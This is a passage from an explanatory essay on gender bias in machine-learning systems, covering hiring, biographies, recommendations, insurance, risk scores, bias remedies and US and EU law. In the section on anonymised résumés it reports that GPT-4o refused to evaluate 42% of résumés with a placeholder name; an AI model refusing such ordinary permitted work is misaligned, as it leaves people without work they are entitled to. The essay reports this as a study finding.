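Retellings differ on whether Amazon had also deleted names and gender from the data. Dastin mentions neither step, so the case shows that a model can penalise words associated with women but doesn't test what deleting gender does. Dastin also doesn't report what the models learned to predict. If it was past hiring decisions, label bias could explain the result. If the models instead favoured résumés similar to those Amazon already had, the shortage of women could have been enough to produce it.

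Gender bias was only one reason the project failed. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were almost random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

### Bias in Bios

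De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from their biographies, with and without explicit signs of gender. They collected 397,340 English biographies, covering 28 occupations, from a public archive of web pages. Each biography began with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers used the occupation in that sentence as the label and gave the classifiers only the rest of the text.

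In one version of the experiment, the researchers gave the classifiers all the remaining text. In the other, they first deleted the person's first name, gendered pronouns and the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms". They tested three kinds of classifier. The simplest recorded which words appeared, another averaged the words' embeddings, and the third was a neural network that processed the words in order.

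With names and pronouns included, the simplest classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set, and their share of those the classifier recognised was lower:

(14.6% × 54.5%) / (14.6% × 54.5% + 85.4% × 71%) = 11.6%

A recruiter who used this classifier to find surgeons would therefore start with a pool that was even more male than the profession. If the surgeons it recognised in each round became the pool for the next, and the two rates stayed the same, women's share would fall to 4.4% after five rounds.

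Deleting names and pronouns reduced the gaps between women's and men's true positive rates and left overall accuracy roughly the same. But some occupations still had large gaps, which still correlated with each occupation's gender mix. The table shows the correlation between women's share of an occupation and women's true positive rate minus men's.

| Classifier | With names and pronouns | Without them |
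|---|---|---|
| Words present | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

These correlations measure how closely the gaps follow each occupation's gender mix, not how large the gaps are. A positive correlation means that the classifiers tended to do worse on women in mostly male occupations and on men in mostly female ones.

The remaining text still contained clues to gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained other classifiers to guess gender from the edited biographies, using equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations. The simplest classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%. The most useful words for the neural network included "women", "husband" and "mother". The network that predicted occupations also gave "women" more weight when names and pronouns were removed.

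A simple case shows why such clues produce gaps that follow the gender mix. Suppose a biography fits a surgeon and a physician equally well, and women are 15% of surgeons and 50% of physicians. The pronoun "she" multiplies the odds that the person is a surgeon by 15/50, or 0.3. A word that is twice as common in women's biographies as in men's multiplies them by:

(0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 1) / (0.50 × 2 + 0.50 × 1) = 0.77

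The word is a weaker clue than the pronoun, but it also counts against a female surgeon. If women made up the same share of both occupations, neither clue would change the odds.

Gaps can also remain for reasons that don't involve guessing gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that women and men may specialise in different areas of the same occupation or describe their work differently. A classifier that learned mainly from male surgeons might then more easily recognise the kinds of surgery men tend to do.

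The researchers also tested how much the classifiers trained on the full text relied on pronouns. They removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the gendered words. This changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies with the simplest classifier, 12.2% with averaged embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network. Some of the changes followed stereotypes. The simplest classifier recognised some female rappers as rappers only after the swap, and it had originally labelled 14.7% of them as models.

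Deleting words from the training biographies may not remove what a model has learned elsewhere. The neural network trained without pronouns still gave "she" a lot of weight when it appeared in the test text, because its word embeddings came from other web pages that included pronouns. Proskurina and colleagues later used the same biographies to study repeated training. They found an overall gap of 10.3 points in a small language model before they trained it on any of the biographies.

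### Anonymised résumés and language models

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found that removing names from résumés almost eliminated the gender gap in five language models' scores. The models rated 60 Japanese-format résumés from 1 to 10 under women's and men's names. The same résumé scored an average of 0.16 points higher with a woman's name, and telling the models to disregard names and gender didn't significantly change this. In an analysis of the effect of names, removing them reduced women's advantage from 0.139 points to about 0.004.

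However, the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so they were identical once the researchers removed it, and any remaining gap could only be noise. The test shows that the names caused the preference for women, but not that anonymising real résumés would remove every clue to gender. Anonymising also created a practical problem, because GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés in which a placeholder replaced the name.

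Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested the clues that remain when a résumé has no name. They took 100 résumés written for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with women or men from four ethnic groups. They used the F1 score to measure how well Gemini 3 Flash, one of the 18 models they tested for hiring bias, guessed gender. This score reflects both how many people of each gender a model identifies and how often its guesses are right. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

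| Personal details in the résumé | F1 score for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.98 |

When the models scored each résumé separately, the male versions ranked higher than the female versions in all four ethnic groups, by about one place out of eight. In direct comparisons with a résumé that had no personal details, the male versions did better for Chinese and Caucasian candidates but worse for Indian and Malay ones.

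These differences were fairly small. Tan and colleagues measured how often each group had a résumé with the top score for a job. The average gap between the best and worst of the eight groups was about 6 percentage points, and ethnicity mattered more than gender. The researchers chose stereotyped details, such as "building custom PCs" for men and "baking pastries" for women, so real résumés may contain weaker clues. Some details, such as membership of a robotics club, could also be relevant to the job.

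A language model that helps write a résumé can add its own clues to the applicant's gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, using 40 different names for each profile. They then deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms. Guessing whether the original name was male or female would be right half the time, but a simple classifier was right for 82.5% of the résumés by GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% by a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

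The strongest clue to gender was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used "Fachmann", a grammatically masculine word for a specialist. Replacing "Fachmann" with a neutral form did not hide the choice, because the new form still differed from "Fachkraft". The profiles were the same for women and men, so the names must have caused the difference. Leininger and colleagues advise applicants to leave their names out when they ask a model to write a résumé. The study measured whether gender could be recovered, not whether employers or screening programs treated anyone unfairly because of it.

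Deleting names may remove only part of a pay gap. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The two versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in names, titles, pronouns and some descriptive phrases. For example, one woman was described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while her male counterpart was a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

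Each model played two kinds of recruiter. In all ten combinations of model and recruiter, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions, or about $590 to $1,690 a year on a $60,000 salary.

The researchers then separated the effect of names from that of wording in 300 of the résumés, using four of the models. Stereotypically male wording raised the estimated salary in all eight combinations of model and recruiter when the name, title and pronouns stayed the same. A male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four when the wording stayed the same. In those four, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, so deleting them would have left at least two fifths of it. Some of the wording effect may not be gender bias, because a recruiter could reasonably expect a technical lead to earn more.

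### Podcast recommendations

A recommendation system can learn gendered patterns from what people choose, even if it isn't given their gender. In *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation*, Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained one of Spotify's podcast recommendation models with and without users' gender. The model represents each user and podcast as a list of numbers, and training moves users' lists closer to those of podcasts they play. In Spotify's data, most true crime listeners were women and most sport listeners were men, so users of the same gender tended to get similar lists.

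The researchers trained a second model to predict gender from the lists for 9,500 women and 9,500 men. It was right for 99.3% of test users when the recommendation model had received gender and for 82.9% when it had not. They also measured how strongly true crime podcasts were associated with women and sports podcasts with men. Removing gender reduced the score for this association by about a fifth, from 612 to 481.

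These associations may do little harm in podcast recommendations, since someone who plays true crime may want more of it. But companies often reuse such lists in other systems. A team could then build a model that uses information about gender without seeing a gender column. Beattie and colleagues tested the lists, not the recommendations, so their results don't show whether removing gender made the recommendations fairer or more useful.

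### Insurance after the Test-Achats ruling

A 2004 EU directive required equal treatment of women and men in the supply of goods and services but allowed an exemption for insurance. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of that exemption for life insurance, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In 2011, the European Court of Justice ruled in their favour and ended the exemption from 21 December 2012. Insurers across the EU can no longer use gender to calculate individual premiums or benefits in contracts made after that date, according to EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority.

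The price-comparison service Uswitch (2013) compared British car insurance quotes for more than 20,000 drivers before and after the change. One month later, average premiums had risen by 8% for women and fallen by 6% for men. Women had been paying 14% less than men, and that gap had shrunk to 2%.

Young women faced the largest premium increases, although estimates vary. Uswitch found a 50% rise for women aged 17 and 18. Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22% after gender-based pricing* (2013) reports a 22.1% rise, or £231, for women aged 17 to 19.

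These figures are early evidence about quotes, and other market changes may have affected them. More than three years later, Newcastle University (2016) still described the evidence on the ruling's effects in Britain as limited. It also pointed out that the court required only equal treatment, which insurers could have provided by lowering men's premiums instead of raising women's.

If an insurer wants to collect the same total as before, a shared price has to be the average that a gender-blind model would calculate. Suppose insuring a young man costs £2,000 a year and insuring a young woman £1,200, and 60% of the drivers are men. The shared price is:

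0.6 × £2,000 + 0.4 × £1,200 = £1,680

Women's premiums rise by 40%, while men's fall by 16%. The change is larger for women because they were the smaller group and started from a lower price.

Insurers could still consider a driver's car, occupation and mileage, which can all act as proxies for gender. But the gap had fallen to 2% after a month, so together these features preserved little of the original difference. Insurers may have relied on them more later, once they had claims data from the new policies.

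Removing gender from pricing can favour women in other kinds of insurance, such as annuities. An annuity pays a fixed income for life, and women live longer on average, so an insurer that can use gender will offer a woman less per year than a man for the same lump sum. A shared rate raises women's annual income and lowers men's.

### Criminal risk scores

Risk scores used in US courts can overstate women's risk of reoffending, just as the lending model in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* overstated their risk of default. Larson, Mattu and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica (2016) examined COMPAS, a commercial score, in Broward County, Florida. Of the people COMPAS rated as high risk, 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years.

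If four fifths of the high-risk group were men, a judge who applied the group's average rate to everyone would overstate women's risk by 11 percentage points and understate men's by less than 3.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* found that women also reoffended less often than men with the same score. The high-risk category covers several scores, but women having lower scores within it therefore cannot fully explain the difference in reoffending. The developer keeps the formula secret, so outsiders cannot be sure what role gender plays in it, but a gender-blind model would make these errors.

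In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen his COMPAS scores, objected that the tool took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument. It accepted that using gender could make the scores more accurate, and noted that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both women and men. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on gender. However, the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how long the sentence should be.

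### Labels and proxies in each case

The table applies the earlier distinctions between trustworthy and biased labels and between strong and weak proxies. The language models had no recorded hiring outcomes to learn from here. But when two versions of a résumé describe the same qualifications, preferring one because of gender is an error, like the false gap that biased labels create.

| Case | Labels | Proxies | Effect of leaving gender out |
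|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's tool | Unknown, possibly biased | Strong | Unknown, because Dastin reports only that Amazon neutralised certain terms |
| Biographies | Mostly trustworthy | Moderate | Helped, but gaps remained |
| Japanese résumés | No outcomes, but any gap is an error | None after removing the name | Helped by removing a preference for women |
| Résumés with other clues to gender | No outcomes, but a gap is an error if the clues are irrelevant to the job | Often strong | Likely to help only partly |
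| Podcasts | A fairly reliable record of listening | Strong | Did little to remove gender information |
| Car insurance | Mostly trustworthy claims records | Weak | Made prices less accurate, at women's expense |
| Criminal risk scores | Uncertain, because arrests may not reflect offences equally for women and men | Too weak to correct the scores | Harms women by overstating their risk, if the records are accurate |

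Removing gender from the biographies takes away a disadvantage for female surgeons, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that deleting gender does harm when labels are trustworthy and proxies are weak. The results differ because of how gender affects the predictions. Women are safer borrowers and drivers on average, so a model that uses gender will usually estimate a lower risk for a woman, and she loses that advantage when gender is removed. Women are also a minority of surgeons, so a classifier that uses gender is less likely to identify a woman as a surgeon, even when she is one.

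## Rebalancing, correction and the laws on using gender data

A developer who finds gender bias can change the training data, the training process or the finished model's answers. Most of these remedies require knowing each person's gender, which the law sometimes stops a company from asking about.

### Resampling and reweighting

The simplest way to correct a skewed association is to change how much each record counts. A developer can copy records of scarce combinations, discard records of common ones, or give each record a weight:

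weight = (gender's share of the data × label's share of the data) / share of the data with both

In the collection of 1,000 photographs described at the start, half the people were women, but women made up 80 of the 100 people in kitchens. Each picture of a woman in a kitchen gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.1)/0.08 = 0.625, and each picture of a man in a kitchen gets 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. The 80 pictures of women then count as 50 pictures, and so do the 20 pictures of men.

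An early test showed that a model can still pick up gender after this kind of balancing. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) discarded pictures from COCO and imSitu until each object or activity appeared about equally often with women and men. They then trained a second program to guess a person's gender, first from the correct labels and then from the model's scores for those labels. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

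| Pictures | Gender guessed from correct labels | Gender guessed from model's scores | Recognition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.2 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% | 48.2 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 76.9% | 41.0 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% | 34.6 |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels but much less from the models' scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on unlabelled clues, like the hairnets in the earlier cooking example. Part of the difference may come from the test, because the second program received the labels as yes or no but the scores as exact numbers, which hold more information. Balancing also discarded nearly three quarters of the COCO pictures, which helps explain the lower recognition score.

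Adding pictures avoids that loss. Bahiru and colleagues combined several face collections to create BalancedFace, which evened out 189 combinations of age, race and gender. The table shows how often a classifier trained on each dataset correctly identified a person's gender.

| | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.0% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| Black men | 92.5% | 75.8% | 73.5% |
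| East Asian women | 88.2% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| East Asian men | 70.1% | 68.2% | 74.1% |
| Women aged 60–69 | 68.0% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Men aged 60–69 | 93.5% | 88.4% | 85.5% |

The gap between Black women and Black men almost disappeared, partly because the classifier did worse on the men. A 22-point gap remained among people in their sixties. Bahiru and colleagues appear to have tested each classifier on faces from its own dataset, so some of the differences may come from how hard the test pictures were.

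Rebalancing had equally mixed effects in the medical datasets described earlier. Biderman and colleagues call such interventions trial and error, because no theory predicts how a change to the data will affect the model.

### Text with the genders swapped

For text, developers can add a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped, so that "he" and "she" appear equally often in the same contexts. Hossain and colleagues used this method to reduce BERT's bias. They corrected its use of "he" and "she" with only about 6,800 news sentences, each containing one of those pronouns and one of 60 occupations.

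Before the extra training, when BERT filled a blank near an occupation, it gave one pronoun on average about 2.4 times the probability of the other. After the training, the ratio was about 1.06. For men's and women's names, the ratio fell from 2.6 to 1.4. The model remained about 92% accurate at judging whether film reviews were positive.

Hossain and colleagues measured the bias on the same 60 occupations they had used to choose the training sentences, so the correction may be weaker for other jobs. They focused on pronouns and names, and plan to extend the method to other gendered terms, such as "father" and "mother".

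Automatic gender swaps can also produce false or garbled text. One changed Timothy Geithner, a former US Treasury secretary, to "Cynthia Geithner", and "this guy" to "this feminine". Swapping the pronouns in a sentence about pregnancy would teach a model something untrue about most men.

### Fairness penalties

Developers can also change what training tries to minimise. A fairness penalty adds the gap between women and men to the usual error:

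total = average error + λ × gap in true positive rates

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the gap counts in training. In the blood-marker example, men supplied 90% of the records and the best shared cut-off was 60, which missed a third of ill women. Lowering the cut-off to 40 would close that 33-point gap but raise the overall error from 2% to 18%, so training will choose 40 only if λ is above 0.16/0.33, or 0.48. Below that value, the cut-off stays at 60. At a cut-off of 40, the model catches every ill woman but wrongly flags a third of healthy men.

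The penalty moves the errors from women to men because the model still applies a single cut-off to two different patterns. Bahiru and colleagues describe a penalty of this kind, but they trained the classifiers in the table above without it, so their results do not show whether it works.

### Removing gender from internal representations

A related penalty punishes the model for revealing gender. In adversarial training, a second program, the critic, tries to guess gender from the model's internal representation of each picture. The main model trains to recognise objects while making the critic fail:

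main model's total = recognition error − λ × critic's error

Wang and colleagues tried this on the original, unbalanced pictures. The share of people whose gender a new program could guess from the model's scores fell from 70.5% to 64.9% for COCO and from 76.9% to 62.7% for imSitu, while recognition scores fell by only about 2 points. Combining the method with balanced data lowered the shares to 54.9% and 57.5%, but cut recognition scores by 10 to 15 points compared with the original models.

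Some leakage is unavoidable if the model is accurate. In the original COCO data, gender can be predicted from the correct labels alone 67.7% of the time, so a model that recognised every object perfectly would leak at least as much. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) later compared several methods and found shortcomings in adversarial training. The best method in their tests shares most of the network between groups but gives each group its own final layer.

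One program may also be able to detect gender in a representation when another can't. Many removal methods find the directions in a representation that separate women from men and delete those directions. This protects only against programs that use weighted sums of the representation's numbers. Suppose each person's representation is two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, which always match for women and always differ for men. Each number averages zero for both genders, so there is no difference in averages to delete, but multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

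In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) tried to close this loophole with two networks. The first turns a representation into a new list of numbers, and the second is trained to rebuild the original from that list plus the person's gender. Because the second network receives gender separately, the list does not need to contain it. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and any statistical link, straight-line or not, between the list and gender.

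They tested the method on the biographies from *Bias in Bios*. Using BERT's representations, other programs could guess gender correctly only about 56% of the time, close to chance, but could still predict profession correctly about 74% of the time. When gender was equally hard to guess, two versions of the previous best method allowed correct predictions of profession only about 56% and 61% of the time. With representations from the language model LLaMA, programs predicted profession correctly about 81% of the time, but could still guess gender about 63% of the time.

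Simai and colleagues proved that their method removes all information about gender, and nothing else, if the rebuilding is perfect and the list is fully independent of gender. Real training may not meet these conditions. The proof also assumes that gender is unrelated to everything worth keeping, which is not true of occupations. Most surgeons in the biographies were men, so knowing that someone is a surgeon is evidence of their gender. Simai and colleagues warn that removal does not guarantee fairness and that incomplete removal can give a false sense of protection.

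Other recent work reports the same trade-off. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) predicted profession with about 85% accuracy from representations already tuned for that task, but gender could still be guessed about 60% of the time. They say that guaranteeing the best possible removal remains an open problem. In the controlled tests in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), existing methods either revealed a significant amount about the attribute being removed or destroyed all the useful information.

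### Thresholds and calibration by gender

After training, a developer can interpret a model's scores differently for women and men without changing the model. In the blood-marker example, a cut-off of 60 for men and 40 for women removes every error. Calibration by gender replaces each score with the observed rate of the outcome among people of the same gender who received that score. If women with an estimated default risk of 11.2% default 8% of the time, the lender changes their estimate to 8%.

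In practice, the scores of ill and healthy people overlap, so equalising one measure between men and women can unbalance another. In the earlier heart-condition example, the model caught 80% of ill men but only 60% of ill women, and 80% of the people it flagged in each group were ill. Suppose a lower threshold for women catches 4 more ill women but also flags 6 more healthy ones. The model now catches 16 of 20 ill women, or 80%, the same rate as for men. But only 16 of the 25 women it flags are ill, or 64%, compared with 80% of the men it flags.

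Calibrating by gender does more harm when the labels are biased. In the earlier loan example with biased labels and weak proxies, women and men both defaulted at 10%, but the records showed 14% for women. A gender-blind model estimated 12% for everyone. Calibrating it by gender would raise the estimate for women to 14% and restore the false gap that leaving gender out had removed.

### Separate models for women and men

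Separate models for women and men can give each feature a different weight for each gender. In the European car-loan data, for example, having three or more children raised the odds of default much more for women than for men. Adding a gender variable to a standard scoring formula could not capture this difference, because it would change every woman's score by the same amount.

With funding from USAID, the US foreign aid agency, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) tested separate credit models for women and men in *Equitable AI Challenge*. They used records from a delivery app, such as orders for groceries and medicine, to score people with little or no credit history. Compared with a single model for everyone, separate models could give more women access to credit without raising the default rate.

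The summary calls these findings preliminary and does not give the size of the increase. Chioda and colleagues had repayment records only for approved applicants, the selective labels problem described earlier. Splitting the data can also leave too few records for one gender, as in the heart-failure study, where a model trained only on women was less accurate for them.

### Hidden changes to image prompts

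Some developers edit users' prompts. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to prompts. Biderman and colleagues say this made the pictures look diverse but left the underlying bias intact.

The share of prompts that needs changing depends on the job:

share of prompts to change = (target share of women − current share) / (1 − current share)

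If 10% of the chief executives an image generator draws are women, adding "female" to 44% of the prompts would raise the share to half. But if 90% of the nurses it draws are women, the same change would raise the share of women to 94%. A company would therefore have to measure each job separately, and measure again whenever the model changed.

Changing the training data is not yet a precise alternative. Biderman and colleagues point out that training a model on pictures with the desired share of women does not reliably produce that share in its output, and that no current training method does.

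### Matching the remedy to the skew

These results support choosing a remedy that fits the fault in the records. The last row of the table covers data that may be complete and correct, even though the same feature means different things for women and men.

| Problem | Suitable remedy | Remedy likely to fail | When gender data is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-representation | Collect more records of the scarcer gender | Copying the few existing records, which adds no new information | When collecting and testing |
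| Label bias | Replace the labels with a measure that lacks the same fault | Adding records with the same kind of labels, or calibrating to them | When auditing the labels |
| Uneven measurement | Measure the feature equally well for both genders | Adding records measured in the same way | When auditing the features |
| Skewed association | Reweight the data or add swapped text, then test the model again | Balancing the labels and assuming that the model is fixed | During training and testing |
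| Different patterns in women and men | Use gender as an input, or separate models | Training one gender-blind model on equal numbers | For training and for every decision |

Most of these remedies need gender data only while a company develops or tests a system. Even the removal method of Simai and colleagues needs it only during training. But gender inputs, separate models and separate thresholds require each new applicant's gender, so they conflict most directly with laws against using gender in decisions.

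### US lending law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids US lenders to consider gender when judging whether someone is creditworthy. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which also limits what lenders can ask. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender generally may not ask about an applicant's sex, but there are exceptions:

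- Lenders must ask for it in many mortgage applications, so that regulators can monitor discrimination.
- Many small-business lenders must ask about the sex of a firm's main owners.
- Any lender may ask in order to test its own compliance, if it tells applicants that answering is optional and that it cannot discriminate on the basis of the answer.

A credit card company can use the self-test exception to ask applicants their gender and check for gender bias, but it cannot use the answers to decide who gets a card. It may also ask how many dependants an applicant has, if it asks women and men alike. It can then base its decision on the number of dependants, which may affect women and men differently, but not on gender itself.

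A policy has a disparate impact when it applies equally to everyone but harms one group more, without a sufficient business reason. A gender-blind model that overstates women's risk could fit that description, because it applies one formula to all applicants. Regulation B's "effects test" for disparate impact had helped people challenge such models, but the CFPB removed it in a final rule of April 22, 2026. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the rule, which also states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact claims. The CFPB says the change brings the regulation into line with the Act.

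The rule also prohibits lenders from using sex as a shared criterion in special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit to disadvantaged groups. Lenders can therefore no longer use these programmes to direct credit to women. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the changes, says they took effect on July 21, 2026.

The new rule does not settle what the Act means, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups sued in federal court in Massachusetts to stop the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this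 the second such suit. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

A second CFPB rule, issued on May 1, 2026, reduced the data that small-business lenders must report. They no longer have to report prices or reasons for rejection, which will make it harder for outsiders to check whether women pay more. Lenders must comply by January 1, 2028.

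The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for women and men on employment tests, so they cannot correct bias in a hiring test by setting separate thresholds.

### EU data protection and the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to sensitive data, which it calls "special categories" of data. These include ethnic origin, religion, health, sex life and sexual orientation, but not sex or gender. Some related facts, such as a pregnancy or a medical record of gender transition, may be covered because they reveal information about health.

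Companies need a legal basis for collecting gender, and they may collect only what their purpose requires. In January 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a French rail company did not need to know whether customers were "Monsieur" or "Madame" to sell them tickets. A company that wants gender data for a bias audit should therefore be able to explain why the audit needs it.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools, process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the data's retention period ends.

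A lender that compares only women with men does not need this exception, because gender is not one of the special categories. It may need the exception to check results for Black women separately, since that requires data on ethnic origin.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed widening the exception as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The proposal would cover companies that use AI systems as well as those that provide them, extend to systems that are not high-risk, and replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary". It does not change what companies may do unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, and they could change the wording first.

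Under the EU rules that Kelley and colleagues simulated, a lender may collect gender data but not use it to decide on a loan. The lender could use the data to audit a model, reweight its training records or remove gender from its representations, but not to give women and men separate models or cut-offs.
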